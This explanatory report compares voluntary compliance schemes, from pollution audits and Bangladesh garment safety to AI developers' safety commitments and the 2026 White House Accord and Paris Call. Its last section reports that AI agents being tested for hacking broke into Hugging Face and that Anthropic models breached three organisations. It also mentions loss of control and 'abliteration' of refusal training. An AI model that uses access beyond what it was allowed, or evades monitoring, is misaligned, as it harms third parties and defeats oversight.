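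- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

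### More honest reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

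The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the reduction did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants under the new system also cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures the usual spread of the readings). The improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction was only about 0.11 standard deviations.

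Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% when the plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to punish the violations they revealed.

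The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised it. The changes also depend on one another. For example, a higher fee without back-checks would have let auditors take the extra money and keep inventing results. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but they warn that the effect might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

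The results make it more plausible that certifiers' dependence on their clients weakened the later version of Responsible Care. However, Gujarat's auditors had an unusually simple task, and a second team could check their work by measuring the same chimney ten days later. Back-checks would be harder for a chemical company's management system, a bank's risk model or the internal controls of an AI developer under the White House Accord of 2026, because two honest auditors could reach different judgements.

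### Two schemes after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Foreign clothing companies responded with two five-year schemes. According to the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018), both combined factory inspections and repairs with promises that their members would keep buying from Bangladesh.

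More than 180 brands, retailers and importers signed the larger scheme, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, together with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The International Labour Organization provided the chair. Member companies had to make their suppliers repair hazards by fixed deadlines, and had to agree commercial terms that let the suppliers pay for the work. If a company failed to do this, the unions could take it to binding arbitration. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Why all companies sourcing apparel from Bangladesh should join the 2018 Accord* notes that the Accord also published a repair plan for every factory on its website and updated it regularly. Outsiders could therefore see who was late.

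Almost 30 companies, most of them American, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its members included Walmart, Gap and Target. An interviewee in Upstream Journal's *Worker rights* said that only the Accord obliged brands to provide or secure money for repairs. A status report by NYU Stern (2017) lists the American and Bangladeshi governments and some trade unions among the Alliance's founders. But its signatories were companies, and unions could not enforce the companies' promises as they could under the Accord.

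The two schemes can help show whether it matters that outsiders can enforce the companies' promises. Both had industry backing, so neither shows what would have happened without it.

### The arbitrations

IndustriALL and UNI brought the first claims under the Accord in 2016, against two brands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases and required the unions to keep the brands' names confidential. According to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*, the dispute was over whether the brands had made their suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable.

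One brand settled in December 2017. IndustriALL reported that the other agreed in January 2018 to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work in supply chains. The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) says the two settlements together would ensure repairs at more than 200 factories.

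The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) confirms that the tribunal closed both cases that July because the parties had settled. By then the brands had met all the settlement terms, according to IndustriALL (2018). The tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord, so the cases set no precedent on how much a company must pay. But they showed that a company could have to pay a substantial sum for failing its suppliers, and that no government could veto the claim. In the Kimberley Process, by contrast, a single member could block a sanction by objecting.

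### Similar repair rates

The reported figures do not show the Accord clearly ahead of the Alliance, as it should have been if binding arbitration had been the main reason factories became safer. IndustriALL's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists* put the Accord's repair rate at 84% at the fifth anniversary of the collapse. The Alliance claimed 93% in its final annual report, published several months later, and said 428 factories had completed all "material" repairs in their initial plans (Fibre2Fashion's *93% remediation in Alliance-affiliated factories complete*).

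An earlier Accord report gave its rate as 81%. At that point, only 107 factories had finished every repair from their first inspections, although 603 had completed at least 90%, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. The Alliance's apparent advantage may come partly from the word "material", since a factory could meet the Alliance's standard with minor faults unrepaired.

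Each scheme also calculated its rate from its own set of factories. Suppose nine factories have fixed 95% of their faults and a tenth has fixed 30%. The average is 88.5%, but dropping the tenth factory from the scheme raises it to 95% without any repairs. If a factory supplied companies in both schemes, repairs the Accord demanded would also have raised the Alliance's figure.

A factory can also have a high overall rate while its most dangerous faults remain, because it may complete many cheap repairs before it strengthens a column or installs fire doors. The Accord's steering committee later decided to revise how it calculated progress. Since January 2026, reports on the website of the International Accord, the scheme's successor, have separately shown progress on the fire, electrical, structural and boiler repairs most likely to save lives.

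Deaths are a better measure of safety than repairs. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that factory fires killed 414 garment workers in Bangladesh between 2006 and 2009, roughly 100 a year. In the five years after Rana Plaza, about 40 workers died in garment factories, or 8 a year. The fall is large, but we cannot tell from it which scheme contributed more. Major fires and collapses are also so rare that one disaster could change the average greatly.

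In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) attributes the Accord's success to the real power it gave workers' representatives and the obligations it placed on brands. The two schemes' similar repair rates make this harder to prove, though they don't refute it. Both schemes had inspectors, large buyers that the factories depended on, and intense public attention after a disaster, and these may have produced most of the repairs. Arbitration could still have mattered for the slowest companies, because its effect on a few of them would barely change the average repair rate across all the factories.

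The schemes differed more clearly in how long they lasted. The Alliance ended its work in December 2018 and announced a follow-up initiative to keep training workers (Clean Clothes Campaign). The Accord's members negotiated a new agreement for the period after May 2018, and its successor was still publishing inspection results for individual factories in 2026.

The first Accord was binding on the companies that signed it, but renewal was voluntary. Shortly before it expired, 124 companies had signed the new one, more than half of the original members. Some of the others refused because they thought their suppliers were almost safe. IndustriALL complained that these companies would get "a free ride", buying from safer factories without sharing the cost.

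### The measured effects of treaties

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, examined what treaties achieve in general. According to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records over ten years. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, and combined the results of 82 in a statistical analysis.

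*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. In these fields, enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only one of four design features that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

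The finding on enforcement agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that faced severe penalties. Oversight may still be useful, because somebody must detect a breach before it can be penalised, and analysing each feature separately can miss the benefit of combining them.

Governments also choose which treaties include penalties, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply or care enough about the problem to act anyway. Treaties with enforcement would then look more effective even if the penalties did nothing. If deeper agreements need heavier penalties, as Downs and colleagues argue, enforcement and ambition will often go together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

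The treaty associated with the most harmful effects was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, some of the harm that the studies attribute to the treaty could be due to the kind of government that signed it.

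The team's measure has a further limitation. To combine studies of such different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is usually calculated as

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error,

where the standard error expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Imagine two treaties that each reduce pollution by 5%. If one study has a standard error of 1 percentage point and the other of 5, their Z-statistics are 5 and 1, although the treaties worked equally well. A high value can therefore reflect a precise study instead of a powerful treaty.

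The sample is also unrepresentative. It covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and researchers tend to study treaties that are famous or have good data. Koremenos avoided this bias in *The Continent of International Law* by drawing a random sample from all the agreements that governments had submitted to the United Nations, but she used it to explain how states design agreements, not whether the agreements work.

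Hoffman and colleagues set out their method in advance in a protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. It planned comparisons by policy field, enforcement and number of countries involved, which limited their freedom to pick whichever gave a striking result. Their study's title is still stronger than the evidence supports. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties without measurable effects either failed or had not received enough rigorous study. Their advice that most new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort depends on those treaties having failed.

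### Forty schemes that companies helped govern

The treaties in that sample bind governments. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 international schemes that set standards affecting human rights, including Fairtrade International, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil and the UN Global Compact. Each scheme has a governing body drawn from several groups, such as companies, governments and campaigners. More than 10,000 companies take part, including 13 of the world's 20 largest by revenue.

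MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, concluded that the schemes do not reliably detect abuses, hold companies to account or provide remedies for victims. Companies had protected their own interests throughout the schemes' design and operation, and the systems for finding and correcting abuses were weak. A scheme could help a company that sincerely wanted to improve, but it could do little once that goodwill ended.

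Social Accountability International certified a clothing factory in Pakistan as safe three weeks before a fire there killed nearly 300 workers. In 2019 two other schemes certified tea as free of slavery although the plantations paid some workers as little as 14 cents a day. These cases show that certificates can be badly wrong, but not how often, because MSI Integrity selected them as examples of failure.

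The broader conclusions rest on ten years of work, including hundreds of interviews and more than 1,500 pages of the schemes' rules. This is good evidence about how the schemes operate, but it does not measure how much abuse they prevented. That would require comparing these workplaces with similar ones outside the schemes, as economists did with chemical plants inside and outside Responsible Care.

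Access to evaluations was also limited. MSI Integrity evaluated the Kimberley Process and other schemes in an early pilot. When it asked for permission to publish the results as working drafts, two schemes agreed, two declined and the Kimberley Process did not answer (MSI Integrity's *Pilot MSI Evaluations*). Outsiders therefore saw only the drafts on schemes willing to face criticism.

MSI Integrity wants binding regulation instead of reliance on voluntary schemes, and since 2020 it has campaigned for businesses that workers or affected communities own and govern. These aims give it a reason to emphasise the failures of company-backed schemes, although it still sees a role for them as places to build trust and experiment. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, which reviewed voluntary schemes in 2015, is a conservation charity that campaigns for environmental laws, so it has a similar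 interest. These interests are a reason to look closely at how each organisation chose its cases and defined success, but they do not make its evidence false.

### Why these studies do not isolate industry support

Measuring the effect of industry support would require comparing similar agreements with and without it. The treaty review grouped agreements by subject, design and negotiating forum, but not by whether the main regulated firms had backed them. MSI Integrity looked only at schemes run by several groups, nearly all of which depend on companies taking part. In Bangladesh, companies backed both schemes. In Gujarat, industry opposed the audit requirement, and the audits were still corrupt. This shows that enforcement can fail without industry support, but not how often it does.

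Even a large sample that recorded firms' positions would not show whether firms support agreements that are already weak or make them weak by getting involved, because both would produce the same correlation between industry support and weakness. Comparing the drafts of a random sample of agreements would help to separate the two explanations, but it would not reveal any clauses that negotiators left out from the start because they expected firms to object.

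### How much industry backing tells us

A calculation with invented numbers shows why industry support may be weak evidence even if it really does go with weak agreements. Suppose that 60 of 100 agreements are weak and 40 are strong. Firms back 90% of the weak ones and 60% of the strong ones, so they back 54 weak agreements and 24 strong ones. The chance that an agreement with industry backing is weak is therefore

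54 ÷ (54 + 24) = 69%.

Before learning that firms backed the agreement, we would have put the chance at 60%. Their backing raises our estimate by only nine percentage points, to 69%, because firms also back most of the strong agreements.

Reading about failures makes it easy to overestimate this effect. Someone who studied only the weak agreements would find that industry supported 90% of them, but that figure doesn't show how likely an industry-backed agreement is to be weak. That likelihood also depends on how many strong agreements firms support.

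In this example, a lack of support is more informative. Firms decline to back 22 agreements, and only 6 of those are weak, so the chance that an agreement is weak falls from 60% to 27%.

The answer also depends on how selective firms are. If they backed only 30% of the strong agreements, the chance that a backed agreement was weak would rise to 82%. If they backed weak and strong agreements equally often, the chance would stay at 60%, because their support would not indicate whether an agreement was weak. None of the large reviews provides the figures needed to determine how selective firms were.

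Knowing who checks compliance could be more useful than knowing whether firms back an agreement. Suppose that 80% of weak agreements rely on self-certification but only 20% of strong ones do, whether or not firms back them. An agreement that relies on self-certification then has an 86% chance of being weak, before we know whether firms back it. Learning that they do raises the chance only to 90%. Firms may also support some agreements because they allow self-certification, in which case their support would be even less informative once we have read the text.

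## Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers, 2023 to early 2026

Before 2026, the developers of the most capable AI models made two main sets of promises to governments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both left each company to judge its own compliance. Researchers have since scored companies on the first set. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a central pledge from a safety standard it had written.

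### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models could do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI against problems such as climate change.

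The July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4, so it did not apply to the products companies were selling at the time. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance and did not specify what would count as keeping a commitment.

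*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if it had itself published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024.

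The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight required public reporting. Companies may also have good reasons to keep security details secret.

Security of model weights had the lowest average score, which the study gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the results table gives it full marks. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because companies that made no sound or images received the points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%.

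It is also hard to judge the commitments' depth from the scores. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing made a difference.

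### Thresholds that each company sets

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. The group was more international, with Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

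*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) quotes passages that show how much the text left to the companies. Each company would set the thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, then assess whether its own models had breached them. It would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, but a company that sets a high threshold can keep that promise without doing much.

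Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It no longer promises a written case at that level. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, the only remaining threshold of this kind is a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

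Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had adopted similar ones by early 2026. Even if all 12 companies had signed at Seoul, at least four of the 16 original signatories still had no framework a year after the deadline.

A dispute over Google showed how hard it was to establish a breach. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers report a model's safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. That August, the campaign group PauseAI organised an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. It had earlier said that the March release was experimental and that the model card would come with general availability. The Seoul text set no deadline for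 a model card and appointed nobody to settle such disputes.

### How Anthropic rewrote its own standard

Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a specified level of capability, for example in helping people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures.

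The policy seems to have had some depth. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to develop classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company put this level of protection into effect in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, but outsiders could at least see the safeguards in its products.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states, previously required for more advanced models, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of public safety goals, which it describes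 as "not hard commitments".

The company's main stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview relayed by Slashdot, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

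Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later models might be impossible for any company to build alone.

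Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, when a delay would hurt the company most.

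### Was the pledge worth keeping?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that promises from AI developers are worthless. Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. They expect a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release to attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

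But the old pledge was already conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. That clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

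Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but came to view it more favorably. They think a company should be open about its constraints rather than keep a pledge in its policy that it would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. These are good arguments for replacing the pledge, but they also imply that governments should never have relied on it.

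If the problem is collective action, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds every developer. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies with authority over all developers would probably be best. Williams and Freund argue that the company has not lobbied for stronger regulation as much as its own reasoning implies it should, though they acknowledge that the political climate makes this difficult.

The revision also shows how much control a company keeps over a standard it writes for itself. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but nobody outside has to agree to it. Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May. The Kimberley Process had the opposite problem, because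 any member government could block a rule change.

Anthropic has also limited who can check its work. It must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, and its own officers decide whether both conditions apply. It also chooses the reviewers, although they cannot have a financial interest in the company. A separate yearly third-party review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The certificates chemical companies obtained under Responsible Care had a similar limitation.

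### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the EU's AI Act. The Code describes one way to meet the Act's requirements on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. More than two dozen companies signed it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

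Signatories still write their own safety frameworks, as they did after Seoul, but they must submit them to the European Commission's AI Office. As Paskov and colleagues explain, the Act lets the Office demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, require safeguards, and have a model removed from the market. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

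These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. A few months of enforcement is too little to show how willing the Commission is to use its powers against large developers.

Companies had considerable opportunity to influence the rules. Independent experts drafted the Code, and nearly a thousand participants could comment, but model providers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Lobbying over the Act itself had begun earlier. An interviewee in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power at which the stricter duties apply. Two other interviewees pointed to Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted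 it.

The Act still kept binding duties for general-purpose models, so the companies that wanted none lost on the main issue. The companies' access to the drafters is by itself only weak evidence of capture.

Legal backing matters even for a company that supports safety rules. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic keeps a separate document for these legal duties. Anthropic could drop its pause pledge with its own board's approval, but it cannot drop a legal duty that way.

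### How companies influence AI policy

Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage similar standards elsewhere and inform legislation, and it counts those laws as a success for the policy. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were already worried that the company's policy and the White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation and persuading officials that developers were acting thoughtfully. The voluntary standards may therefore have helped bring about the laws, or they may have kept the laws close to what companies already did. One former congressional staff member suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because that would spare them further spending and force competitors to catch up.

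For the study, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people in government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They showed the interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and direct advocacy, such as private meetings and social events, in 13. Ten interviewees mentioned influence over academic research, often through funding or access to computing power. Nine described how companies control information, for example by withholding details of their training data.

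Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older worry that large companies would seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Most did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. These counts show what a small group of experts considered important, and the group excluded anyone then working for a developer of such models. They do not measure how much any kind of influence changed a law.

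*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied news coverage of major international AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can reveal tactics that official records omit, but journalists are more likely to cover a conflict than a routine consultation. A company can use one of these tactics without getting the rule it wants.

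*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. The study examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied more research and legal sources. This is the opposite of what would be expected if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control the information regulators receive. The finding does not extend to private meetings, one of the forms of advocacy that interviewees described in the earlier study.

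### The case for private governance

Some writers see the danger of capture as a reason to be cautious about new laws. Dickinson argues that hurried legislators who are aware of how little they know will turn to the dominant companies they mean to regulate for expertise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and proposes a mixed system in which the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. Developers could choose to have one of these bodies certify their safety practices, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

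This would give developers a stronger reason to comply than the White House or Seoul commitments did, provided that companies lost the legal protection if they failed their checks. The bodies would examine a company's practices as a whole, because developers constantly update individual models. They could also pass safety information between competitors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

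The protection would take away a way for people harmed by misuse to hold a certified developer responsible. That might be acceptable if the certificate reliably showed that the company had taken more care. But the private bodies would compete for developers, partly on price, and a lenient one could attract more of them. Plants in Gujarat that hired their own auditors could likewise choose lenient ones.

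Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and relies on the government to oversee the certifiers. Assigning certifiers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be a more direct solution. But it would prevent developers from choosing between rival approaches, and Ball considers that competition essential to finding out which kind of oversight works.

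## The White House Accord and the Paris Call, September to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The research organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September (Clubic, *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*). Within seven weeks, both companies had signed an agreement with the White House and another with a small group of governments led by France.

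### What the developers asked for

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that competitors coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

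A company can admit evaluators without anyone else's agreement, but the other two steps depend on competitors and governments. Anthropic had described the same collective action problem when it dropped its pledge to pause. Among competitors, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage, so developers that are behind have more reason to object.

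President Trump did not want binding rules either. Axios reported that by mid-September he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Developers that wanted a federal law could not expect the White House to propose one.

### The Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a domestic agreement, but its signatories sell their products worldwide. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is legally voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

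Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. SpaceX attended on behalf of xAI, which it owns. A White House statement reported by Reuters describes four layers of control: internal controls on the models, a team inside each company, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. The controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as the agents did in July. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

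A company could meet the December deadline by assigning some staff, signing a contract with an auditor and publishing a plan. The auditor may then have no agreed standards to check against for another month. The committee could hold its first meeting on the day the standards are due, with almost no record of compliance to review. On a more generous reading, hiring the auditor early lets it comment on the standards while the company is still writing them.

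The dates are still an improvement on most of what developers promised at Seoul in 2024, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. Outsiders will know which is true only if companies announce whom they have hired and what the auditor may examine. The published milestones do not require companies to release the auditor's findings.

The companies also have their own reasons to keep agents out of other people's computers, since a break-in can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and a halt to training. The Accord may therefore work best against failures that hurt the developer, as Responsible Care did with accidents, and do less about harms that fall mostly on other people.

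### What the Paris Call contains

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. About 50 people took part in person or by video. France published the text as a press release, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch foreign ministry classed it as a diplomatic statement, and neither government described it as a treaty. The full text, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains no deadlines.

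Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing the most capable models and managing their risks. They would focus on the risk that models help people with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on loss of control, in which an AI system evades human attempts to monitor or stop it. An existing international network for AI measurement could help make results comparable between countries.

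The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods, risk assessments and stress test results. If two developers report the same test in the same way, a customer or regulator can compare their models without relying on either company's description.

But the Call leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, and its model does alarmingly well on four that involve weapons. If the developer withholds those four as sensitive, the repository will show only the 16 reassuring results. Developers could instead publish the four scores without details that could help someone build a weapon, or give the full results to a government in confidence.

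The signatories commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" for incidents. However, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A duty on developers to report incidents promptly would not have helped during those four days, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. This suggests that a useful reporting system would also have to collect reports from victims, and that developers would have to watch their agents closely enough to recognise an incident.

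Developers make a clearer promise about shutdown, committing to have mechanisms that can stop the models under their control, including during training and internal use. That scope matters because the July agents were running in a test, and a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them. The text doesn't specify when developers must use these mechanisms, so the promise is weaker than BetaKit's summary of it as shutting systems down "when things go awry".

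A developer cannot switch off copies of a model once other people have downloaded its weights. The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of openly available weights, but do not say how to balance the two.

On liability, governments recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. They want to protect victims and give companies "legal certainty for their economic development". A law could provide that certainty either by making developers pay for all the harm their models cause or by capping their payments at a small sum, and the Call does not favor either approach.

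Governments also commit to give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels. These could be important because employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored its own test results.

### Who signed

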